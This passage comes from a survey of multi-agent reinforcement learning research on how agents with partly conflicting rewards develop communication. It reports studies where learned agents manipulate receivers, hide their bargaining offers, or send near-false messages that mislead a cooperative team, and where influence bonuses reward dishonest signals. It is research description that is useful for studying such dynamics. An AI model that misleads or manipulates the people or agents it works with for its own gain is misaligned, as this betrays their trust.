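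Repeated play is another possible exception. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a learner playing against a copy of itself can learn to cooperate in a game where each side does better in any single round by defecting. The learner remembers the previous round, so it can respond to what its copy just did.

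## Learners whose interests partly conflict, 2020 to 2026

After the negotiation experiments, many researchers believed that selfish agents can't learn to talk to each other. Noukhovitch and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this belief didn't fit the economic theory of cheap talk. They tested it by increasing the conflict between two learners in small steps.

### Two targets on a circle

In their game, the sender sees its own target, a random point on a circle. The receiver's target lies $b$ degrees further round, but the receiver can't see it. The sender sends one symbol, the receiver picks a point, and each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. At $b=0$ their losses are identical. At $b=180$ the targets are opposite each other, so any point closer to one is further from the other, and the losses always add up to 180 degrees. Without communication the receiver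 can only guess, and each agent's loss averages 90 degrees.

Each agent had its own network and learned only from its own loss. The researchers tested values of $b$ from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30. For each value, they searched 100 combinations of training settings and averaged every result over five random seeds. With the best settings, the agents' combined loss rose steadily with $b$. The agents clearly communicated when $b$ was at most 90 degrees, but from about 120 degrees the information they conveyed became erratic and negligible. So selfish learners could develop a code with standard methods and no special reward for communicating.

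The combined loss somewhat exaggerates how steadily information declines. The two targets are $b$ degrees apart, so the losses add up to at least $b$ even if the receiver knows both targets exactly. Part of the rise would therefore occur even if no information were lost. The result at 120 degrees is stronger evidence of lost information, because a good code could still have cut the combined loss from 180 to 120, and the agents achieved almost none of that reduction.

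Noukhovitch and colleagues took their results to confirm the theory of Crawford and Sobel, but their game uses a circle, which changes what the theory predicts. The sales manager's rule, that each cell has to be $4b$ longer than the one before it, still applies. Because a circle has no end, the cells would have to keep getting longer all the way round, and the first cell, which comes after the last, would have to be longer than the last. No such code exists for any $b$ above zero, so babbling is the only equilibrium as long as the receiver gives one fixed answer to each symbol, as it did here.

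The agents still managed to communicate because they never reached an equilibrium. Noukhovitch and colleagues note that the agents generally didn't converge to fixed rules, but kept their losses low as the rules changed.

### When the receiver wins

Suppose $b=120$ and the sender uses a fixed code that reveals its target exactly. The receiver adds 120 degrees and loses nothing. The sender loses 120, more than the 90 it would lose by babbling. Their combined loss of 120 is the lowest possible, so anyone judging by that number would call this perfect communication.

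Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation and reserve the word communication for cases where both agents do better than they would without a channel. Here the receiver exploits the sender, although manipulation usually suggests a cunning sender. The robots did something similar when they found food by following light that no robot had evolved to use as a signal.

This happened when the researchers replaced the symbols with a continuous message, a number drawn from a bell curve whose mean and variance the sender's network controlled. The messages became more informative, but at 120 and 150 degrees the receiver came very close to its target, while the sender's loss was usually close to $b$. This pattern held in most of the training settings, with the sender losing roughly $b$ degrees more than the receiver.

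Babbling would have been better for the sender, and Noukhovitch and colleagues suspect that a technical problem kept it from learning to do so. When they had the network control the logarithm of the variance instead, most of the manipulation disappeared, and the two losses were fairly even at 120 degrees. A sender can therefore be informative simply because its training procedure is bad at teaching it to conceal things, so an informative signal is weak evidence that the sender benefits from it.

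To choose between training settings, they suggest summing the squares of the two losses, which penalises one-sided outcomes. At $b=120$, the sum of squares is $0^2+120^2=14{,}400$ if the receiver wins completely and $60^2+60^2=7{,}200$ if the losses are split evenly. The plain sum is 120 in both cases.

### The bargainer that hid its offers

Noukhovitch and colleagues then repeated the negotiation experiment with selfish agents. Without a communication channel, the agent that moved first took nearly everything. Adding cheap talk changed almost nothing, whereas the original experiment had found a fairly even split. They spent several weeks looking for the cause, with help from the original researchers, but couldn't reproduce the earlier result.

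The agents may have stayed silent because inventing a code was too hard. An experiment tested this by giving them a much easier channel. Each message was the agent's actual proposal, and the agent only had to learn which of its three numbers to hide, so it could communicate by hiding nothing. The second mover revealed its proposals, but the first mover learned to hide all of its own.

This was in the first mover's interest, because the second mover readily accepted proposals it couldn't see, and the first mover earned less when its proposals were visible. At least in this version of the game, one of the selfish agents had learned not to communicate, rather than both having failed to learn how.

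The researchers then required an agent to end a game by repeating the last proposal exactly instead of accepting it. Under this rule, both agents did equally badly without a channel. Cheap talk improved both agents' results, although learning was unstable and they still missed much of the possible reward.

The new rule removed the first mover's advantage, but it also gave the agents no reward unless both named the same split. This created a coordination problem that talking could help solve. The experiment is good evidence that both sides need something to gain from communication. It is less clear that selfish agents would start talking in a bargaining game without such a shared problem.

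### One selfish agent in an honest team

On the circle, both agents learned from the start. Blumenkamp and Prorok studied the case described earlier, in which a selfish newcomer learns to communicate with a cooperative team that has stopped learning.

In two of the three tasks, six agents explored a grid and earned rewards for entering cells that no agent had visited. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without blocking each other. The table gives the average return per agent, first for the team and then for the newcomer.

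| Task | Cooperative team only | Newcomer silent | Newcomer sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a whole grid | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Exploring half a grid | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Being able to send messages more than doubled the newcomer's return in every task, at the team's expense.

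The team already had a working code, so we can ask whether the newcomer's messages were false. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate program to reconstruct what a cooperative agent had observed from the message it sent. The reconstructions matched what cooperative agents had seen, but not what the newcomer had seen. In the exploration tasks, the reconstructions from the newcomer's messages showed the wrong cells as visited. The teammates, who were still using the old code, also became wrong about which cells had been visited. This suggests that the program wasn't merely misreading a different code, and that the newcomer's messages come close to lies in Sobel's sense.

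The newcomer misled its teammates only when doing so increased its own reward. It received no reward for the harm itself, and when the researchers gave it a separate area, so that it had nothing to compete for, its messages did not affect anyone's results.

After retraining, the team scored nearly as well as the original cooperative team, and the newcomer did worse than when it had been silent. The lies had worked only while the receivers couldn't adjust. Blumenkamp and Prorok left it to later work to study what happens when both sides keep learning.

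### Advice worth obeying

In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) let a professor and a recruiter both learn in a game about recommendation letters. A third of the professor's students are strong and the rest are weak. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 whenever the recruiter hires anyone.

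With honest letters, each side would earn an average of ⅓ per student. But if the recruiter believed the letters, the professor would have a reason to recommend everyone. Since most students are weak, the recruiter would then do better to ignore the letters and hire nobody, and both would earn nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to this outcome.

A professor who could make a binding promise would do much better. Suppose the professor promises to recommend every strong student and a fraction $q$ of the weak ones. Following the recommendations then earns the recruiter

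$$\frac13-\frac23\,q$$

per student, which is positive as long as $q$ is below ½. With $q$ just under ½, the professor earns nearly ⅔ and the recruiter almost nothing. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. It isn't cheap talk, because it requires the sender to commit to a rule before seeing the state.

Lin and colleagues replaced the promise with a penalty during training. The training program estimates whether the receiver does better by responding to a message as it currently does than by responding as if it had received another message. If not, the sender's update includes a correction. With this constraint, senders learned the partly honest rule, and receivers learned to follow it.

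The researchers measured honesty as the difference between the probability of sending a given symbol for a strong student and the probability of sending it for a weak one. They ignored the sign because the professor used the symbol 1 for strong students in some runs and 0 in others. The measure is 1 for full honesty, 0 for babbling and about ½ for the professor's best rule. It makes that rule look more honest than a count of information would, since a letter under the rule conveys only 0.25 bits about the student, compared with 0.92 for an honest letter.

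Honesty increased when the researchers required a larger benefit for the receiver or made the penalty heavier, until the sender was already very honest and further increases had no effect. The designer produces this honesty by adding a constraint that brings the recruiter's interests into the professor's training, although the professor's reward still counts only hires. Lin and colleagues mention that a far-sighted recruiter might achieve something similar without the designer, by refusing to hire anyone until the letters became more honest.

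### Both sides learn the sales manager's game

The professor wants every student hired, so without a constraint nothing keeps the letters truthful. In Crawford and Sobel's game, by contrast, the sender and receiver agree at least roughly on which acts suit which states. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two simple learners play it with six states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Each learner kept a table of estimated payoffs and usually made the choice with the highest estimate, experimenting less over time. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

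Most runs ended at or very close to an equilibrium, and the messages became less informative as the bias grew. The learners babbled when the bias was above 0.3, where babbling was the only equilibrium. Below 0.3 they always conveyed substantial information, although babbling was still an equilibrium. Between 0.1 and 0.3 they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Learners can't be expected to do this well in every cheap-talk game, since Babichenko and colleagues proved that even getting close to the sender's best equilibrium can be computationally hard.

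At small biases the learners did worse than the best equilibrium. As in the earlier game with four levels of demand, the sender can't tell very small lies, so full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, half the distance between states. But the learners reported exact states only when the bias was almost zero. By a bias of about 0.05 they were already using a less informative code, which is the best available only above 0.1. Longer experimentation brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

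In one variant, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver's payoff was lower than if it had ignored the messages, and the sender's was higher. Noukhovitch and colleagues would call this manipulation by the sender. It couldn't happen in an exact equilibrium, because the receiver could always switch to ignoring the messages. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect it has to do with ties between the receiver's best acts.

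### A receiver that always keeps up

Calvano and colleagues studied a learning sender whose receiver doesn't need to learn, because it always knows the sender's current rule and gives the best response to it. The receiver is meant to represent people who work out what an algorithm's advice is worth faster than the algorithm changes, such as Airbnb hosts who receive daily price suggestions. The sender never completely stops experimenting, so it occasionally sends every message in every state.

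With no bias, babbling is unstable. Suppose the receiver chooses the act 0.5 after every message, and by chance the sender uses one message slightly more often in state 0.9. The receiver then responds to that message with an act slightly above 0.5. This raises the reward in high states and lowers it in low ones, so the sender uses the message more in high states and less in low ones, and the receiver's response rises further. In the digit game described earlier, a speaker couldn't learn because the listener didn't yet respond to its messages, but a receiver that responds immediately removes that obstacle.

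Calvano and colleagues measured success as the share of the receiver's loss under babbling that the messages eliminate. They proved that any code the learner settles on must eliminate at least a minimum share, which is 98% for the 21 states in their simulations. The runs that started from babbling ended between 98% and 99.5%.

These percentages would be lower if measured in bits, because squared loss gives little weight to small errors. For example, one code gives the middle state its own message and sorts the states on each side of it into groups of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the largest groups at the ends. This code just reaches the 98% minimum but conveys only 2.99 of the 4.39 bits that the sender knows, or about two thirds.

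None of these runs ended in full honesty, even those that started with it. When the receiver gets the message for state 0, it has to allow for the chance that the sender was only experimenting, so it responds with an act slightly above 0. In a state slightly above 0, the sender can then do better by sending the message for 0, and the states near the ends start to share messages. The sender nearly always escaped this pattern if experimentation declined very slowly.

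### The escalator

With bias, learning never settles. Calvano and colleagues proved that the sender can't settle on anything but an equilibrium, and that once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states, it won't settle on any of those either. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the code went through a repeating cycle that they call an escalator:

1. States above a cutoff share one or a few messages. Below the cutoff, the messages nearly reveal the exact state.
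2. The sender wants a higher act than the receiver does, so in each of the lower states it learns to send the message of a somewhat higher state.
3. The receiver lowers its response to that message, because lower states now use it too. The sender therefore abandons it in the higher state and moves to a message that is higher still.
4. Eventually the sender stops using the message that once belonged to the lowest state, except when experimenting. Experiments are equally likely in every state, so the message now tells the receiver almost nothing, and the receiver responds with an act close to 0.5.
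5. In states slightly below the middle, this is just what the sender wants. With a bias of 0.1, for example, it wants 0.5 when the state is 0.4. It adopts the abandoned message there, which separates these states from the lower ones that had been copying them, and the climb continues.

This is the same back-and-forth adjustment that kept exact figures from being an equilibrium for the sales manager and the factory. But while it continues, the factory knows demand almost exactly. In the simulations, both sides did better than in the best equilibrium.

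The sender benefits from repeatedly trying to exaggerate, even though it never gains a lasting advantage over the receiver. As long as the receiver responds correctly to the current code, the bias lowers the sender's average payoff by $b^2$ whatever the code is, as it did for the sales manager, so more information helps both sides equally. The sender therefore gets some of the benefit of a binding promise to be honest.

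Slower changes in experimentation reduced the sender's payoff when interests conflicted, the opposite of their effect without bias. A designer who doesn't know whether a conflict exists therefore can't choose a schedule that is best in both cases.

The escalator depends on a receiver that adapts quickly enough to the sender. Calvano and colleagues found that their results also hold for receivers that learn, provided they learn faster than the sender. They conjecture that with a slower receiver the sender would overshoot, and the cycle might widen or collapse into babbling. Condorelli and Furlan's learners adapted at the same speed and did reach a stable code. But they also stopped experimenting, which would eventually freeze almost any code, so it isn't clear whether the equal speeds or the end of experimentation matters more.

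### How much conflict is too much

Agents trained on individual reward can still communicate, but how much information their messages can carry depends on the degree of conflict and on whether the agents are still adapting to each other. Two selfish learners on the circle exchanged information where no informative equilibrium exists, so calculating equilibria can underestimate how much learners will tell each other. It can also overestimate this, as Condorelli and Furlan found at small biases.

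This makes partial reward sharing more useful to a designer than the choice between "selfish" and "prosocial" suggested. As with the sales manager, a weight of $w$ on the receiver's payoff shrinks the sender's bias to $(1-w)b$. With a bias of 0.4, Condorelli and Furlan's learners would babble. A weight just above ¼ would bring the effective bias below 0.3, where their learners start to communicate. But those learners reported exact states only when the bias was close to zero, so exact reports would need a weight close to 1 or the same team reward for both agents.

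## Credit for messages and mixed rewards, 2001 to 2025

A team reward removes the conflicts of interest that led selfish learners to hide their offers and send false messages. But it also makes credit assignment harder, and the difficulty grows with team size.

### Noise from teammates

Suppose a message raises the team's result by $\delta$, while each of the $n$ members adds independent random variation with variance $\sigma^2$, through luck or through experiments of its own. The sender can estimate the message's effect by sending it in half of $T$ trials, staying silent in the other half and comparing the average results. The difference between the two averages has a variance of $4n\sigma^2/T$. For the effect to stand out by two standard errors, the sender needs

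$$T=\frac{16\,n\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

trials, a number that grows in proportion to the size of the team.

In the example with two food sites, a signal is worth four units to the pair. If each member's intake also varies with a standard deviation of four units, the sender needs 32 trials in a team of two and 1,600 in a team of 100. Rewarding the team's average instead of its sum doesn't help, because that divides the effect and the noise by the same $n$. (The same arithmetic made selection weak among colonies of unrelated robots.)

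In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer compare a team reward to stock options. Options give employees an interest in the company's success, but they usually work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

Under a team reward, some members are likely to contribute little. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which two agents should each press a different switch to unlock a door. If one agent learns to make up for the other's idleness, the team reward does not correct the idle agent.

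Another is that the channel stays at babbling. In Calvano and colleagues' model, a faint chance pattern in the messages was enough to start a code. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it often isn't enough. Suppose the food is on the left on 80% of days. A receiver that learns nothing from the notes does best to go left every day. It should go right after a high note only if the food is then more likely to be on the right, which requires the sender to be more than four times as likely to play high on a right-hand day as on a left-hand day. With any weaker pattern, the receiver still does best to go left every day. Designers also often add a small reward for random behaviour to keep agents exploring, which pushes the sender back towards babbling.

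### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Wolpert and Tumer, who worked at NASA, looked for a reward that would keep the common interest but remove most of the noise. Let $G$ be the team's result, $a_i$ the act of agent $i$ and $a_{-i}$ the acts of everyone else. The difference reward compares the actual result with what it would have been if agent $i$ had done some fixed default act $c_i$, such as nothing at all:

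$$D_i=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(c_i,a_{-i})$$

They named one version the "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

Now compare two acts, $a_i$ and $a_i'$, with everyone else's acts held fixed. The default term is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$D_i(a_i)-D_i(a_i')=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(a_i',a_{-i})$$

The difference reward therefore ranks agent $i$'s acts exactly as the team reward does, but with less noise, because whatever the teammates add independently appears in both terms of $D_i$ and cancels. If only our sender's own variation is left, the sender needs 16 trials, whether the team has two members or 100. When the members' contributions depend on each other, less of the noise cancels.

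Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, had already tested the idea on 168 simulated agents that each chose one night of the week to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors was worth $x\,e^{-x/6}$, which is highest at six visitors and close to zero for a large crowd. The best plan was for six agents to go on each of six nights and the remaining 132 to go on the seventh.

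The researchers tried three rewards. After 2,000 weeks, a typical group with difference rewards had found the best plan and was scoring 13.05 a week, while a group with the team reward was scoring 6.01. The team reward also led to the best plan, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as difference rewards took.

The third reward divided each night's value equally among the agents that came. Agents given this reward spread out evenly over the week and scored only 3.25. They spread out because an agent that leaves the crowded night for a night with six visitors raises its share from practically zero to 0.31. With the difference reward, the same agent would stay on the crowded night, because a seventh visitor slightly lowers the other night's value and the agent's reward for moving is about −0.03.

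The equal shares added up to the team's result but still gave the agents conflicting interests, as profit shares did for Holmström's partners. Difference rewards don't have to add up to the team's result, so they can give each agent its own credit while keeping a common interest. The agents receive different rewards, but none can gain by misleading a teammate if that lowers the team's result.

### Counting the receiver's response

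A message affects the result only through what the receiver does, so its difference reward must account for the receiver's response. In the two-site example, the pair eats twelve units if the sender signals and eight if it stays silent. If we replace the signal with silence but leave the receiver at the site it went to, the pair still eats twelve, and the signal's difference reward is zero. If we let the receiver respond to the silence, the signal earns $12-8=4$ and silence earns 0. A reward based on the sender's own intake would instead favour silence, because the sender eats eight units when silent and six when it signals.

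Wolpert and colleagues handled such knock-on effects with a general method that replaces everything the agent's act influences with fixed values, without working out what would really have happened. They proved that this also keeps each agent's interest in line with the team's. For a message, the method would have to replace the receiver's later acts as well.

A difference reward can also give no credit for useful information. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that when the values of items add up, an agent's difference reward is the total value of the items only it secures. So if two scouts report the same food, neither gets any credit, because the team would have found it anyway. That is the right incentive for each scout separately, but both may learn to stop reporting at the same time, and the team then goes without that food until one of them reports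 again.

Computing the default term often requires a simulator and a separate rerun for every agent, and it isn't always clear what the default act should be. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both problems by training an extra network, called a critic. During training, it sees the whole situation $s$ and estimates the team's future reward $Q$ for any combination of acts. The update for agent $i$ then uses

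$$A_i=Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})-\sum_{a'}\pi_i(a')\,Q(s,a',a_{-i})$$

where $\pi_i(a')$ is the probability that agent $i$ chooses act $a'$. Instead of a fixed default, this subtracts the average over everything the agent might have done. If our sender signals half the time and the critic has learned the values 12 and 8, the average is 10, so signalling gets a credit of +2 and silence gets −2. Foerster and colleagues show that the subtracted term doesn't change the update on average. It only reduces the noise.

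Since $Q$ covers future reward, it can reflect how receivers will respond to a message, provided the critic has learned this. The critic still learns from the noisy team reward, but its input includes every agent's action, so it can account for much of the variation that a single agent can't. Foerster and colleagues tested their method in small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit saw only its surroundings. The method clearly improved on similar ones, but the test measured how well the units fought, not what they told each other.

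A more recent approach is to ask a language model who deserves the credit. In Lin and Shi's system, a model reads a description of the task and judges each agent's latest act from that agent's point of view. The instructions tell it to assume that teammates will do their part, so an agent earns nothing by covering for an idle one. Agents learned faster and earned more than with individual rewards that people had written by hand. However, nothing guarantees that the model's judgments agree with the team's result, as a difference reward does by construction. (Researchers have since used similar methods to reward individual messages in teams of language models.)

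### Bonuses for speaking and listening

Better credit helps an agent learn what its messages achieve, but messages have no effect while the listener ignores them. Eccles and colleagues therefore added two bonuses for using the channel, one for the speaker and one for the listener, while keeping a shared team reward and separate networks.

The speaker's bonus rewarded messages that varied overall but depended on what the speaker had seen. This is close to rewarding mutual information, but rewarding that directly worked badly, so the researchers aimed for a moderate amount of randomness in each situation. For the listener's bonus, they trained a version of the listener to predict the listener's choices without seeing the messages. The bonus was larger when the listener's actual choices were further from this prediction.

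Neither bonus depends on whether the messages are useful, and Eccles and colleagues point out that most ways of maximising the bonuses don't help with the task. The bonuses are meant to get either the speaker or the listener to start using messages. Once a listener reacts to messages, even at random, the speaker's choice of message affects the reward, so the speaker can improve that choice through ordinary learning.

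In the first test, each agent saw one handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to name the sum of the two digits. Without communication, the listener could be right only a tenth of the time. The second test was a treasure hunt in a maze with four tunnels. One agent could find the treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it, but only after a long search. The table shows how many of 50 training runs did clearly better than agents could without communication, and the average final reward in the treasure hunt.

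| Bonus | Digit sums, successful runs | Treasure hunt, successful runs | Treasure hunt, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Speaking | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

In a typical successful treasure hunt, when one particular symbol was sent, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. When the researchers overrode the channel and sent this symbol constantly, the other agent reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 under normal messages. So the code passed the tests for both signalling and listening.

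The code was still poor, because the speaker reported on only one tunnel and left its partner to search the other three. Both would have gained from a fuller report. A pair can get stuck with a code like this, as robots did with their poison code.

All of these agents had identical interests. If their interests partly conflicted, the bonuses would push a speaker to reveal information it should hide and a listener to react to messages it should ignore. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that this could make agents easier to exploit. A code that develops this way is also weak evidence about the agents' incentives, because the designer rewarded them for communicating.

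### Payment for influence

Natasha Jaques and colleagues used a related bonus with agents that had individual rewards. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they paid a speaker for changing what others did. Let $p(a\mid m)$ be the probability that a listener chooses act $a$ after message $m$, and let $p(a)$ be the average of this over the messages that the speaker might have sent. The bonus for influencing that listener is

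$$c=\sum_a p(a\mid m)\,\log_2\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)}$$

which is zero if the message makes no difference.

The experiments used two games in which agents earn points by eating apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, which earns no points. In Harvest, the agents share a limited supply of apples. With the influence bonus, agents learned faster and collected significantly more apples in total for most of the training. In Cleanup, training the messages on the influence bonus alone worked best.

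Jaques and colleagues also found that, without the bonus, a speaker's symbol had almost no relation to a listener's next action. With the bonus, speakers used symbols more consistently to announce their own actions. Listeners responded strongly, but only at certain moments, since influence was above its average less than 10% of the time.

Rewarding an agent for influence could also reward manipulation. Jaques and colleagues argue that a listener learns only from its own reward, so it will stop reacting to messages that don't help it. In their data, agents that others influenced more also received more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But this comparison covers 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, so a setting that made agents learn better could have raised both influence and reward.

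The reply also depends on how quickly the listener learns. Suppose the receiver still follows every note, and the sender plays each note half the time. A true note raises the probability that the receiver goes to one site from 50% to 100%, which earns the sender 1 bit. A false note earns the same, and so does a note chosen by tossing a coin. The bonus favours truth only if lying makes the receiver stop listening soon enough to matter to the sender. Jaques and colleagues say that their result may depend on repeated interaction, and that lying might be advantageous between agents that meet only once.

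An influence bonus can reward dishonest messages even when the receiver responds perfectly. In the earlier example, a professor recommends every strong student and a fraction $q$ of the weak ones, and the recruiter does best to follow these letters as long as $q$ is below ½. If the recruiter always follows them, the professor's average influence is the entropy of the letters, which is highest when half of all students get a recommendation. With a third of the students strong, that happens at $q=\tfrac14$. Honest letters would give the professor a bonus of 0.92 bits per student, while recommending a quarter of the weak students would give the full 1 bit and halve the recruiter's payoff. The recruiter would still do better following the letters than ignoring them, so it has no reason to stop.

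Eccles and colleagues tried the influence bonus in their own tasks, where both agents had the same reward. None of their 50 runs with digit sums succeeded, and they found no significant improvement in the treasure hunt. Their explanation is that the most influential message for a given listener need not depend on anything the speaker has seen. The speaker also seems to have been unable to gain any influence in their tasks.

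*MAGIC* (2026) measures how much an agent's action changes its teammates' future situation, then uses the team's results to decide how much of that influence to reward. Influence that hurts the team should therefore earn less, which addresses the case of a manipulator inside a team. The method relies on a shared team result, so it doesn't help with agents whose interests conflict.

### Small teams in a larger population

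Another way to reduce noise is to share rewards among fewer agents. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, put six agents in Cleanup and gave each the average reward of its team. Two teams of three and three teams of two both collected more apples than a single team of six, even though only the single team fully aligned each agent's interests with the population's. Six agents rewarded individually did worst, because most of them waited for another agent to clean the river.

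The difference came from how the agents divided the work. When the six agents were split into smaller teams, four usually picked apples while two cleaned. When all six were on one team, two usually picked while four cleaned, so the river was cleaner than it needed to be and too few agents were picking. A drawback of smaller teams was that, with three teams of two, one whole team could rely on the others to clean.

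The same researchers let 30 agents play the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs an agent $c$ and gives its partner $b$. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether its partner is a teammate, and the chance of this is $\nu$. On their assumptions, cooperating gains the agent $(b-c)/2$ with a teammate and loses it $c$ with a stranger, so it pays if

$$\nu\,\frac{b-c}{2}\ge(1-\nu)\,c\quad\Rightarrow\quad\nu\ge\frac{2c}{b+c}$$

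With $c=1$ and $b=5$, the threshold is one third, but in a population of five teams the chance of meeting a teammate was only one fifth. The agents could see which team their partner belonged to, so they had good reason to defect against members of other teams. They still learned to cooperate with everyone. With $b=2$, they cooperated only with teammates.

Radke and colleagues see this as a cooperative convention that spread beyond the team. Poor credit assignment could also explain it. When an agent in a team of six gives up 1 point to help a stranger, its own reward falls by only a sixth of a point. Larger benefits also make the team's reward vary more, which makes such a small loss easier to miss. If that's the reason, better credit assignment would make these agents less generous to outsiders.

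In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) worked out why a moderate team size can be best. An agent gets no apples at the moment it cleans the river, but if a teammate is eating one then, the cleaner gets a share of the reward, which encourages it to clean again. This is more likely with more teammates. But as a team grows, its average reward approaches a constant that hardly depends on what any one member does, and they proved that the information in the reward falls to zero in the limit. If the rewards were summed instead, the effect of an action would stay the same size, but the growing noise would hide it.

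In a simple test with four locations, where an agent had to visit one location to make a reward available at another, a single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward. Each pair earned 66.5% of what was possible for two agents, and larger teams gained less and less from their extra members. Teams of two to four also generally did best in Cleanup and in a larger foraging game. In Cleanup teams of six, some agents cleaned the same stretch of river, which wasted part of their work.

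These experiments measured cooperation and the division of labour. Because the agents had no channel for messages, the results can't show whether smaller teams would develop better codes. They might, given the argument about noise, but the argument about incentives suggests they would have less reason to share information with other teams.

Designers can also mix the levels. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2023), Radke, Larson and Brecht gave each agent a weight $\psi$ on its own reward, $\phi$ on its team's average and $\omega$ on the average of the whole population. For teams of $n$ in a population of $N$, this puts the following weights on individual payoffs:

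| Whose payoff | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent's own | $\psi+\phi/n+\omega/N$ |
| A teammate's | $\phi/n+\omega/N$ |
| Anyone else's | $\omega/N$ |

They found that some populations with partly selfish agents earned more in total than populations in which agents shared all rewards. As with OpenAI's Dota team, some self-interest made it easier for agents to see the results of their own actions.

Raising $\psi$ gives an agent clearer credit for finding food. The drawback for communication is that the agent also has more reason to keep the food to itself. Where a designer can compute a difference reward, it avoids this trade-off because it makes credit clearer without changing whose payoff counts.

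### Motives from evolution and kinship

A designer can let the weights evolve instead of choosing them by hand. Wang, Hughes and colleagues did this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), using Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent had a small extra network that turned the recent rewards of all the players into an internal reward. The agent learned by reinforcement learning from its own apples plus this internal reward, while evolution slowly changed the extra networks.

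Whether the agents learned to cooperate depended on whose success decided which motives survived. Cooperation did not develop well when evolution selected motives by the success of individual agents in randomly mixed groups. The agents did learn to cooperate when all the players in a group shared one motive network and evolution selected these networks by the group's total reward.

This is a sensible division of work between the two levels. Selection by group results measures individual skill poorly, as the robot colonies showed, but here it only has to shape a small set of motives, and each agent learns detailed behaviour from its own reward. The study measured cooperation and fairness, not messages, but an evolved motive that gives weight to others' rewards should affect a sender's incentives in the same way as a weight that a designer sets.

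Rosseau and colleagues (2025) took their reward weights from biology, giving each agent a set of genes and basing its reward on inclusive fitness. In networks of agents playing prisoner's dilemmas, the results agreed with Hamilton's rule.

Unlike team membership, relatedness doesn't sort agents into separate groups. One agent may share half its genes with each of two others that have no genes in common. It then has a stake in both, so in a signalling game it would have reason to inform them, even if they had no reason to inform each other. Rosseau and colleagues studied cooperation rather than communication, so this remains a prediction.

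### Rival teams

*On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measured messages and tested whether competition between teams would improve communication within them. Each team had a questioner and an answerer. The answerer saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape, and the questioner had to name two of these features after a short exchange of symbols. Both members of a team received the same reward.

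The researchers connected two such teams in up to three ways. They could let the teams overhear each other's symbols, show each team the other's task and object, or make one team's reward depend on the other's result. The winner was the first team to get every training example right. During the final test, they blanked out everything that came from the other team. The table gives the average accuracy on new objects over ten runs, and the last column averages the two teams.

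| Connection during training | Winning team | Other team | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% | 48% |
| Linked rewards | 68.5% | 43.8% | 56% |
| Overhearing and shared tasks | 75.8% | 41.1% | 58% |
| Linked rewards and overhearing | 78.3% | 28.3% | 53% |
| All three | 77.2% | 28.9% | 53% |

A team trained alone scored 45.6%. Messages also seemed to become more informative. The mutual information between the answerer's symbols and the questioner's guess was 0.68 for a single team and 0.83 for the winners with all three connections. Liang and colleagues conclude that competition encourages better communication.

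Much of the advantage disappears when we count both teams. The winners improved, but in several versions the other team got worse, and the average rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points in the versions shown here. It fell slightly in the versions with only overhearing or only shared tasks. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 29 points in the table. The gain may still be real for a designer who needs one good team and can discard the other, but it is weaker evidence that rivalry makes teams communicate better in general.

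It's also doubtful whether the teams were rivals. With linked rewards, a team that answered correctly received the same reward whether or not the other team did. The penalty for a wrong answer was ten times as large if the other team was right, so a team could benefit from the other's failure only when it also failed. One of the best results came from teams that overheard each other and saw each other's tasks but had separate rewards. Overhearing may have helped simply by giving the networks more varied input during training.

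A stricter test would reward each team for the other's mistakes and let it choose what its rival could overhear. Team members would have reason to keep their code informative for each other while making it useless or misleading to the other team. Liang and colleagues measured only how much the messages revealed within a team, so their results don't show what a rival could learn from those messages.

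## Language models rewarded for their own results, 2023 to 2026

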